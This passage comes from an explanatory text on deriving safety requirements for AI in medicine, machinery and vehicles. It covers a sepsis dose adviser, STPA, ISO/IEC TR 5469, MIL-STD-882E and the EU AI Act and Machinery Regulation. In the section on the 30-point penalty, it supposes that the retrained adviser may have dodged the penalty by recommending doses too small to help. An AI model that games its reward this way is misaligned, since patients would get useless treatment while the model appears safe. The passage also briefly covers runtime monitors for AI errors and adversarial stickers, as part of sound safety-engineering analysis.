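| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid (up to 20 ml per hour) | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
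| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, high pressure in the central veins, and over 10 litres of surplus fluid | Highest fluid dose (over 240 ml per hour) | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Blood pressure here means the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. The traditional target in sepsis is above 65. The pressure in the central veins is a rough sign of how full the circulation is. Festor and colleagues call it a poor one, but the records contained nothing better.

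Doctors are unlikely to have neglected more than half of the patients in scenario A. The untreated patients tended to be less ill than the others, so their doctors may have tolerated a low blood pressure. Some were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude such patients. In scenario B, a patient with narrowed arteries after a brain haemorrhage may need an unusually high blood pressure. The label "unsafe" therefore covers both mistakes and deliberate decisions, and the records don't separate them.

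This makes doctors a weaker reference system here than drivers are for trains. A requirement to be no worse than doctors would allow the model to leave half of the patients in scenario A untreated. The original AI Clinician met that requirement because it chose the unsafe dose less often than doctors in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C was not statistically significant.

### A penalty of 30 points

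Festor and colleagues then changed the reward. Each decision that matched one of the four scenarios now cost 30 points, and they trained the model again:

| Who decides | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors. The doctors' total of 21,489 is uncertain, because the counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more. The scenarios may overlap, or one of the figures may be wrong.

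The penalty reduced unsafe advice but fell far short of eliminating it. The four conditions arose about 158,000 times, and the retrained model still recommended the unsafe dose in about 12% of these cases. The penalty is only one term in the total reward, so the model still recommends an unsafe dose wherever the other expected rewards outweigh it. The researchers chose the figure of 30 points by trial and error, because it was enough to change the model's behaviour, rather than deriving it from the damage potential. They used the same figure for all four scenarios.

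The retrained model also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure. But scenario A applies only if the patient gets no vasopressor at all, so the model could also have avoided the penalty by recommending doses far too small to help. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the recommended doses were adequate.

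A fixed rule in conventional software could prevent all four kinds of advice. The required property would then be that the adviser never displays a dose that falls within the scenarios. Doctors sometimes have good reasons for such a dose, so the rule should withhold the recommendation and leave the treatment to them. Developers can test this strict requirement and state it without an error rate. However, it covers only the extremes and does not ensure the quality of the remaining advice.

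To measure that quality, the researchers estimated how much reward the model would have earned if doctors had followed it. The estimate fell from 99.5 for the original model to 90 for the retrained one, compared with 0 for the doctors. Some decline was inevitable because the new reward deducts points that the old one didn't, so the drop doesn't show that the penalty made treatment worse. The estimates are also weak evidence that patients would do better under the model than under their doctors, because nobody had followed the model's advice and the researchers had to infer the results from other treatment decisions.

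An adviser can also score well on average but give poor advice for some patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a similar estimate to test another sepsis adviser on 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions. For patients with abnormal values in several organ systems, they scored 2.98 points lower. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop compared with simpler cases was statistically significant. Doctors most want advice for these patients, so excluding them from the intended use would make the adviser safer but much less useful.

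### From losses to unsafe advice

The experts chose their four scenarios by considering too much and too little of each drug. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, is a more systematic way to search for such scenarios. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even if every component works as designed. The adviser can illustrate its five steps.

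**1. Define the purpose.** Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, here the patient's death or lasting organ damage. They then name the hazards, which are dangerous states of the system, such as "the patient's low blood pressure remains untreated" or "the patient receives more fluid than the body can cope with". Low blood pressure alone doesn't count as a hazard, because it comes from the illness. From each hazard, they derive a constraint, for example that treatment must start before low blood pressure damages the organs.

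**2. Model the control structure.** The adviser recommends a dose, the doctor prescribes one, and a nurse sets the pump. Information about the patient comes back through monitors, laboratory results and the electronic record. The doctor can also examine the patient, but the adviser has only the record.

**3. Find the unsafe control actions.** Analysts go through four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

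| Type | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|
| Not provided | It recommends no treatment although the pressure is below 55 |
| Provided | It recommends the highest fluid dose for a patient with over 10 litres of surplus fluid |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It uses values from the start of a four-hour block, and the pressure has collapsed since |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It keeps recommending a high vasopressor dose after the pressure has recovered |

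Scenarios A and C belong in the first row, D in the second, and B in the second or fourth. None of the four scenarios covers late advice.

**4. Look for causes.** Analysts ask how each unsafe action could come about. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes a possible cause: some fluid losses never reach the electronic record. The AI may then recommend more fluid even though the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

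**5. Deriving the requirements**

The adviser could display the fluid balance it used and the age of each value, withhold advice when important values are too old, and ask the doctor to check for swelling before a high fluid dose. A more accurate model would still need these safeguards, because it would lack the same information.

STPA uses worst-case assumptions and no probabilities. It therefore suits a system whose error rate nobody can derive, but it can't determine how often late or wrong advice is tolerable.

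### A drone in the wind and a cart near an obstacle

The second step is difficult for systems trained by reinforcement learning, since a single network may make all the decisions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the task into phases and tests the trained system in each one. It adds disturbances such as sensor noise, delays or wind and looks for unsafe actions. It uses any it finds to limit the conditions of use or improve the training, then repeats the analysis.

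They tried this on a simulated delivery drone in a forest. In 20 flights per condition, the drone always got past a single tree in still air, but it succeeded in only 95% of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres per second and 55% at 9 metres per second. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that it is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and with obstacles like those in training. That conclusion is too strong, because one failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 25 cm, which they list as a hazard in their analysis. They planned further training with wind and a penalty for flying too close, but don't report the results.

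The 2022 study of the AI Clinician used parts of AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety argument alongside a machine learning component. The six stages of AMLAS cover the scope of the argument, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. The main change is that developers write a training plan and a test plan instead of specifying a fixed dataset, because a system that learns by trial and error generates its own data. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see. Requirements also apply to whole sequences of actions, because a single action may look harmless even when the sequence is harmful.

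Their example is a simulated delivery cart, for which they set three requirements in advance:

| Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The cart passed the general test but failed two requirements near the obstacle, so the separate verification plan was useful. The general test is also less reassuring than it looks, because the cart could have averaged 15.5 time steps and still exceeded 20 on some missions, and with 500 trials the true success rate could be as low as 57%.

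Both methods depend on a simulator in which the system can fail thousands of times without harming anyone. Festor and colleagues point out that no good enough simulator exists for sepsis. Developers of a dose adviser can still vary old records, for instance by delaying a laboratory value, and see whether the advice changes, but they can't observe how the patient would have responded.

### What the doctor's review is worth

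ISO's guidance allows less rigorous development of a device if there is an effective safeguard outside it. In the aircraft example, a missing alert counted as minor because pilots were attentive. Whether doctors justify similar leniency for the treatment adviser depends on how often they stop its dangerous advice.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured this in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors treated six patients and received invented AI advice, which was unsafe for two of the six. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion also count. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

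If doctors stop 83% of unsafe recommendations, about one in six gets through, so the doctors reduce the risk by a factor of about six. At 92%, the factor is about twelve. The lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, starts at a factor of ten. These doctors therefore reduced the risk about as much as a very modest safety function would, and a model that often gives dangerous advice would still be dangerous with them checking it.

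The retrained AI Clinician gave unsafe advice at about 19 in 1,000 decision points. If doctors stopped unsafe advice at the rates from the simulation, they would fail to stop 3 of the 19 cases. In a ward with 20 patients, each receiving new advice every four hours, this would happen once every two to three days. The doctors would also reject about 280 of the 981 safe recommendations, losing much of the possible benefit. These estimates are rough because some of the doses labelled unsafe may have been justified.

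Doctors would probably catch fewer unsafe doses in practice than they did in the simulation. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the researchers asked after each recommendation whether the doctor would stop it. A third of the advice was unsafe, whereas doctors on a real ward might see dozens of sensible recommendations in a row and check the next one less carefully. However, some doctors who let an unsafe dose pass may have had a defensible view. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which covers the same experiment, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels in a pilot.

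The experiment also suggests requirements for how doctors use an adviser. Participants had to state their own dose before they saw the advice, so their initial judgement was independent of it. A real adviser would have to enforce this order if its makers want to rely on the measured rates. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so a ward that lets juniors use the system needs a senior doctor available. In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse tried to persuade each doctor to accept the advice, and two juniors gave in. On-screen explanations are a doubtful safeguard, since doctors looked at them no more often when the advice was unsafe.

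Less extreme errors are harder to catch. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases, for which a panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment. The advice came from the adviser that had done worse in complex cases:

| Advice shown | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | Expected share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
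| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

When given a single recommendation, the physicians did far better than the advice, often by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one. But the advice also raised the share who chose exactly the recommended treatment from 8% to 27%, and this effect was not significantly weaker when the advice was poor. When the adviser wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of physicians who chose them also changed, falling from 16% to 4%. A safety rule that withholds dangerous advice may therefore be better than one that displays doses to avoid.

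Because doctors usually recognise extreme doses, their review can justify a somewhat less strict requirement for these, but hardly for errors that look like a reasonable opinion. If the adviser controlled the pump directly, the requirement for extreme doses could not be relaxed either. Developers also have to test the doctor and the adviser together, because the result depends on both the model's error rate and the doctor's skill. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, none of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice. For difficult cases like these, a manufacturer would have little benefit to justify the remaining risk.

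## An international scheme that sorts AI by its role and technology

The requirements for the sepsis adviser depend on whether it only recommends a dose or sets the pump itself. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the January 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, builds on this idea with a general scheme that sorts AI by its role in the system and by whether engineers have methods to make that kind of AI safe. India has adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). The report offers only non-binding guidance.

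### Roles and classes

TR 5469 calls the role of the AI its usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can decide automatically | A network helps to stop a warehouse robot when something is in its way |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot decide | A model warns technicians that a safety valve has stuck |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide | A model works out the pressure limit that engineers program into the valve's controller |
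| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision | A model proposes test cases for the controller |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A learned controller runs the reaction harder, so the valve has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model on a separate computer plans the plant's deliveries |

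Level C also includes AI that adds protection without being essential to it. Hand Guard is at this level as long as the hood is on the saw, but without the hood it is in practice at level A1, regardless of how the manufacturer classifies it.

The second axis is the technology class. In Class I, existing functional safety standards fully cover the AI. In Class II they cover only part of it, but engineers can find additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III they know of no such methods. The class and the usage level together determine what developers have to do:

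| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards (a formula with two weights opens a valve) | Add requirements for the AI (the warehouse robot) | No adequate method known in January 2024 (the sepsis model sets the pump) |
| D | Apply existing standards (the delivery planner) | The same | The same |

The robot's place in these tables comes from TR 5469, while the other examples apply its definitions. One component can have parts in different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III. Levels A1 to C assume that the AI has stopped learning before it goes into use.

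The class depends on both the application and the network. IFA considered it impossible to prove that the saw's network recognises all hands, which would make the network Class III as a protective device. The warehouse robot also relies on cameras and a network, but its network only estimates the distance to objects. The robot stops for anything in its path, so it doesn't need to recognise people. Developers can check the estimated distances with a tape measure, so Class II is plausible.

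Class II is harder to justify for the other worked example, a car camera that has to recognise pedestrians. The example assigns the camera to this class because methods are available, such as having two people label each picture independently and a third check 10% of them. These checks make the labels more reliable, but they don't show that the car will miss few enough pedestrians.

### Moving the AI to another cell

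Designers can change the requirement by changing how the system is built. Where an AI component can't be tested reliably, TR 5469 suggests separating the risk from the AI, which moves the component to level C. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents three designs that keep an AI component safe. A conventional back-up can take over when a monitor detects a problem, or a supervisor can restrict the AI to actions known to be safe. If neither is possible, several different models can vote.

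These designs shift the difficult requirement to another part of the system. A back-up function helps only if the monitor detects that the AI is wrong, so the monitor needs a limit on how often it may miss an error. A supervisor needs limits that are safe in every situation, and these are easier to find for a steering force than for a dose. Voting needs models that rarely make the same mistake, and shared mistakes were also the weak point of the train's six detectors.

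### One phrase for five levels

For Class II, the table in TR 5469 has the same entry, "appropriate set of requirements", at all five levels from A1 to C. Developers learn that they need additional requirements, but not how strict these should be at each level.

Even within one level, the answer can vary widely. Take the A2 model that warns of a stuck valve. In the vessel example, the valve failed dangerously once in 250 years, and a yearly test kept the probability of finding it broken at 2 in 1,000. If the plant keeps the yearly test, the model can miss every failure and the valve still meets its target. Now suppose the plant relies on the model and tests only every ten years. An unnoticed failure then lasts five years on average. With *m* for the share of failures that the model misses, and immediate repair of those it finds:

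1/250 × 5 × *m* ≤ 0.002, and therefore *m* ≤ 0.1

The model now has to find nine out of ten dangerous failures. It still makes no decisions, so it stays at level A2. To show this detection rate with 95% confidence, its developers need it to detect 29 failures without missing one. A fleet of 1,000 such valves produces four failures a year, so they would have to wait seven years or create faults deliberately. TR 5469 says that the assessment of a diagnostic function depends on how critical it is, but gives no method for calculating the difference.

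### From properties to acceptance criteria

To find the requirements for a Class II component, developers start with properties that the AI should have. TR 5469 discusses six groups:

| Property | Why it matters | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and control | People have fewer chances to correct an AI that acts alone, but their corrections can also do harm | A driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over because the car seems too cautious |
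| Transparency and explainability | Developers need to see how the AI works, and users need to know what led to a result | An explanation is clear but wrong |
| Complexity of the environment | Nobody can describe every situation in advance, and conditions change | A machine runs faster than before, so a distance that used to be safe is now too short |
| Resilience to manipulated inputs | Tiny, deliberate changes can produce a completely different output | Stickers on an object mislead the network |
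| Hardware | Faults in a chip can corrupt a correct calculation | A memory error changes the output |
| Maturity | New technology has unknown risks, and people can become careless with familiar technology | Engineers stop monitoring a system that has worked for years |

TR 5469 allows developers to omit protection against manipulation in some cases where the only possible victims are the attackers. This exception is doubtful for machines, because an operator who tricks a camera in order to work faster is both attacker and victim, and manufacturers have to expect such misuse.

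The three-stage principle turns these properties into criteria. Its stages are acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers choose the relevant properties, break each one into topics, select methods for these topics, and set acceptance criteria.

For the warehouse robot, one property at the third stage is verifiability. One topic under verifiability is how to assess the network's performance. The developers have to define what counts as a correct output and which range of inputs to test. They can then measure performance per pixel, per picture, per sequence of pictures or over the whole dataset. Another topic is when to stop testing, which the developers need to decide in advance by setting a criterion.

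The choice between these measures matters because a per-pixel criterion treats scattered and clustered errors the same. Suppose the network gets the distance right for 99% of the pixels in a picture of 640 by 480. The other 1% would cover as much area as a block of 32 by 96 pixels. If these errors are scattered, the robot can filter them out, but if they are all in one place, they may hide someone's leg.

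Finally, the developers have to argue that all the criteria together satisfy a general principle for accepting risk, such as ALARP or GAMAB. A limit on the network's errors would have to come from this argument, which neither worked example includes.

### Severity and control in an American standard

TR 5469 also leaves the severity of the harm to the standard for the application. MIL-STD-882E (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, combines severity with the degree of control that the software has. The result is a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

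| Control by the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous, with time for an independent safeguard to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only informs decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

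A single death counts as catastrophic. At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Index 2 doesn't require code analysis, index 3 doesn't require code or design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety tests. If a project leaves out work required at index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The project manager must then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

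The standard uses ranks because the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and can't come from historical data. But ranks are coarse. In the vessel example, the index is 1 if the camera that reads the gauge is the only protection. Adding a mechanical relief valve moves the camera to the second row of the matrix, but the index for a fatal accident is still 1, even though the valve lowered the calculated requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 1. Building a filling station next to the vessel made the calculated requirement ten times stricter but doesn't change the index, because the matrix doesn't include how often people are in danger.

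The matrix also treats a formula with two weights and a deep network alike. The code analysis at index 1 achieves little for the network, because the network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. The two schemes therefore complement each other, because MIL-STD-882E helps decide how much evidence a project needs and TR 5469's classes indicate whether the usual kinds of evidence will work.

### From guidance to requirements

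ISO and IEC are developing a successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The main change is the first part, which according to ISO/IEC will set requirements for AI within a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. Engineers are to use it with the functional safety standards for their sector, so severity and integrity levels will still come from those standards. According to the project proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in cars, already draws on TR 5469.

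A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, which ISO/IEC registered in May 2024. Comments on the committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, according to its listing. A committee draft is an early version that national bodies discuss before they vote on the final text.

The group has also considered AI that reduces risk by less than a factor of ten and therefore doesn't reach SIL 1. A system that prevents five out of six accidents reduces risk only by a factor of six, but it would still spare many people an injury. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) describes the group's direction before a meeting in Sydney. Some people want few rules for such systems, but Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs,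 wants developers at least to manage their requirements and versions properly and to prove that the concept works.

On the same mailing list, the veteran safety engineer Chambers (2025) called attempts to write functional safety standards for AI that steers vehicles "fruitless". He argues that nobody fully understands how these systems work and that the best way to reach SIL 4 is to leave the AI out. His argument is strong against relying on a network alone where many people could die, but weaker for systems with other barriers, where the AI may need only a low SIL or none. Kindermann expects that engineers may one day have to defend not using AI that would have prevented an accident.

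Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises how TR 5469 describes AI. He quotes a passage that divides AI into a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm that queries it and plays no safety role of its own. This doesn't fit a fighter aircraft that NASA tested, in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls and kept learning in flight. The network was part of the controller, and a wrong command could endanger the aircraft. The Indian edition words the passage differently and places the knowledge in the model's parameters, which weakens the objection. But an aircraft that learns in flight still doesn't fit any of the levels A1 to C. Ladkin also leaves open what he calls "the big question" of how to translate a model's accuracy into risk.

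### Starting from known weaknesses

Engineers can also start from a list of AI's known weaknesses and turn each into a requirement they can check. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), a paper from IFA, provides such a list. Its first group covers fairness, privacy, and automation and control. The second covers the complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency, security, hardware and maturity.

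IFA's researchers compiled the list from research on AI and compared it with quality assurance methods and with draft laws and standards. They then checked it against fatal accidents to see whether a risk assessment based on the list would have addressed the technical faults that investigators found. The list lacked weak hardware, so they added it. This test was useful, but it can't reveal weaknesses that have not yet caused an accident. The list's strong overlap with TR 5469 doesn't independently confirm it either, because the two texts share whole passages.

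The paper also shows how rewording a requirement can avoid a weakness. A robot arm that must not reach for a human needs a complex network to recognise humans in every posture and outfit. If the requirement instead allows the arm to grip only certain workpieces, the network has to recognise only a few objects that engineers can specify completely. The arm then stops when it encounters an unfamiliar object, so failing to recognise something becomes harmless.

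The reworded requirement still leaves gaps. When a worker holds one of the permitted workpieces, the arm may recognise it correctly but also grip the worker's fingers. It can also hit someone on its way to a workpiece. Engineers therefore have to compare the requirement with the original protection objective, which is to prevent injury to people.

*General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), from DGUV Test, the German accident insurers' testing organisation, contains ten principles. The first is to prefer conventional technology wherever it is sufficient, although DGUV Test expects to revise this as AI improves. The second is that an AI assistance system, such as Hand Guard, doesn't count as a safety function. Systems that keep learning must not have a dangerous effect on safety functions, and manufacturers must monitor how their products behave in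 use.

Some of the principles are easy to check, such as the requirement that the system store all the data behind a decision, with a timestamp, for a certain period. Such records made it possible to reconstruct how Uber's software classified the pedestrian. Other principles are too general to test, such as the one that data quality "shall be monitored and ensured". An assessor first needs to know which data matter and how many errors are acceptable.

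### Four steps to a yes or no

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* describes how to make general concerns testable:

1. A team of AI, safety and subject experts lists the weaknesses that apply. Problems with synthetic data, for instance, matter only if the developers use such data.
2. They break each weakness down until they can measure it. For a driverless train, "lack of robustness" includes fog and heavy rain, which are no concern for a vehicle inside a factory.
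3. They set a requirement for each part that is either met or not met.
4. They measure the system, correct it where it falls short, and repeat this until it meets every requirement.

Some requirements do not need a measurement. For example, to guard against a poor choice of model, the developers must justify their choice and at least *n* independent experts must approve it, where *n* depends on how critical the application is.

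The method is meant to demonstrate the absence of these weaknesses, but a passed test shows only that the system met the chosen threshold. That threshold can be misleading, even in the paper's own example. The researchers suggest scoring the train's track detector by intersection over union, the measure of overlap from the stop-sign example. Suppose the camera sees a straight, level track starting 10 metres ahead. The visible area of the track beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance, so everything beyond 100 metres makes up only 1% of the total. A network that marks the track perfectly up to 100 metres and nothing beyond would score 0.99, although a train travelling at 100 km/h needs several hundred metres to stop.

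Developers who start from the network's weakness would test it in fog and rain. They would also find that it has to recognise the track several hundred metres ahead if they start from the possible collision. They need both starting points to set a useful requirement, such as a minimum score in heavy rain for the part of the track beyond 100 metres. The researchers warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, and want the experts to discuss what each result means for the whole system.

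### Where the two directions meet

For some weaknesses, developers can calculate the threshold from the protection objective. Suppose a warehouse robot may miss no more than 1 in 10,000 people who step into its path. From the list of weaknesses, its developers identify glare and dust on the lens as difficult conditions, which together affect 3% of these encounters. In normal conditions, the robot misses 1 person in 100,000. With *d* for the permitted miss rate in glare or dust:

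0.97 × 0.00001 + 0.03 × *d* ≤ 0.0001, and therefore *d* ≤ 0.003

The robot is allowed to miss up to *d* = 3 in 1,000 people in difficult conditions. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the developers need about 1,000 independent encounters in glare or dust without a miss. If the company hangs a curtain over the loading door and glare no longer occurs, the share of encounters in difficult conditions might drop to 2%, and *d* could rise to 4.5 in 1,000. The protection objective determines the total allowance for misses, which the developers divide among the listed weaknesses. A weakness that nobody has listed gets no share of the total and no test, even if it causes most of the misses.

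The calculation doesn't work for weaknesses that have no rate, such as a poor choice of model. For these, developers can only demand more care when the possible harm is greater, as IEC 61508 does for ordinary software. An annex to TR 5469 sets graded requirements of this kind for test data. At the low level, the data must include each important risk factor. At the middle level, the data should in principle cover every pair of factors. At the high level, engineers set their own standard, which may include every combination of three factors.

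The stop-sign example has six weather and visibility factors with three or four values each, so this means at least 4 pictures to cover each value, 16 to cover each pair of values and 64 to cover each combination of three. Covering every full combination would take 1,728. More pictures make developers more likely to notice a dangerous combination, but they don't establish a low miss rate. Even if a network recognises the sign in all 16 pictures, its true miss rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. The annex doesn't specify which grade each integrity level requires.

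TR 5469 avoids universal numbers for good reason, since the same miss rate can be harmless in a robot and intolerable in a train. A general scheme could still require developers to publish the calculation that links their test threshold to the tolerable risk. An assessor could then question a specific assumption, such as the 3% for glare and dust, instead of judging whether a set of requirements is "appropriate".

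## European law: from protected interests to required properties

Legislators also derive requirements from possible harm by naming the values to be protected, sorting products by the damage they could do, and attaching duties to each class. Unlike the guidance in TR 5469, these duties are binding, but they rarely include numbers. The most relevant European laws are the AI Act of 2024 and the Machinery Regulation of 2023. The AI Act also covers harm without physical injury, such as discrimination against job applicants.

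### Two routes to "high-risk"

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and it defines risk as engineers do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems. At the two lower levels, it requires at most some transparency.

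A company doesn't calculate a risk to find out whether its system is high-risk. The legislators graded whole categories in advance, and a system can enter the high-risk class by two routes:

- **Products:** The AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and the product law requires an outside body to assess it.
- **Uses:** The AI serves a purpose on a list in Annex III of the Act. The list includes exam scoring, credit scoring and the sorting of job applications.

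The first route depends mainly on the system constitution and the second on the intended use. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. Its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must document this assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so software that ranks applicants is always high-risk.

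*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The accident insurers approved Hand Guard only as an assistance system, but it is probably a safety component under the new definition because its purpose is to prevent injuries. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on the engineers' label to determine a system's legal class.

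### Duties without figures

For high-risk systems, the Act turns the three protected interests into duties for the provider:

| Subject | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable | What is acceptable |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases | How representative, and for which groups |
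| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | Which measure and which level |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system, as far as the risk demands | How many errors people must catch |

Providers must take measures in the same order as in Guide 51, beginning with safer design. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Numbers such as a maximum miss rate enter the derivation at this step, and the provider chooses them.

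The risk management duty starts from the possible harm, while the other duties start from known weaknesses of AI. The European Union lists these weaknesses as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A provider needs both starting points, as with the warehouse robot.

### What applies now

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready:

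| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications (originally August 2026) |
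| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products (originally August 2027) |

A provider that sells the first unit of a screening system before 2 December 2027 can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would count as a significant change.

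The missing figures could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The quality management standard governs how a company works, so it can't specify how many qualified applicants a provider's system may reject.

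Critics object to the amendments for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the duties excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". Trade unions fear a loss of protection, mainly because of how the amendments treat machinery.

### Safety components that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its legislators also graded categories of products, using criteria that resemble those in the risk graph for the saw. The Commission must consider how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, how often and how long they are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. It must also consider accident data from at least the preceding four years.

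These criteria determine an assessment procedure rather than a performance level. Categories that present a serious risk go on one of two lists. Part B is for categories with established standards, and a manufacturer that applies those standards can assess its own product. Part A is for categories where, for instance, standards are missing or risk assessment methods are uncertain, and an outside body, called a notified body, must always assess these products.

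Part A has six categories according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One consists of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another covers machines with such systems built in. The regulation sets three main requirements for control systems of this kind:

- They must keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement.
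- They must allow the recording of safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

According to the regulation's preamble, the manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover how the manufacturer intends the behaviour to evolve. In practice, the manufacturer has to limit in advance what the component may learn. For example, a person detector might adjust itself every night to reduce false alarms. If it may miss no more than 1 person in 1,000, each new version could have to complete 3,000 independent test encounters without a miss before it goes into use. A version that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would still pass this test 5% of the time. If every night's version were that bad, one would pass about every three weeks. Reusing the same encounters would weaken the test further, because the detector could adapt to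 them.

Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) point out in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that "self-evolving" covers only systems that continue to learn in use. Hand Guard's network doesn't, and neither do most of the networks in the earlier examples. One reason to be stricter with systems that keep learning is that they can become unsafe after the assessment. A network that has stopped learning gives assessors a fixed object to test, but it can still miss people in situations that nobody tested.

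### How the two laws interlock

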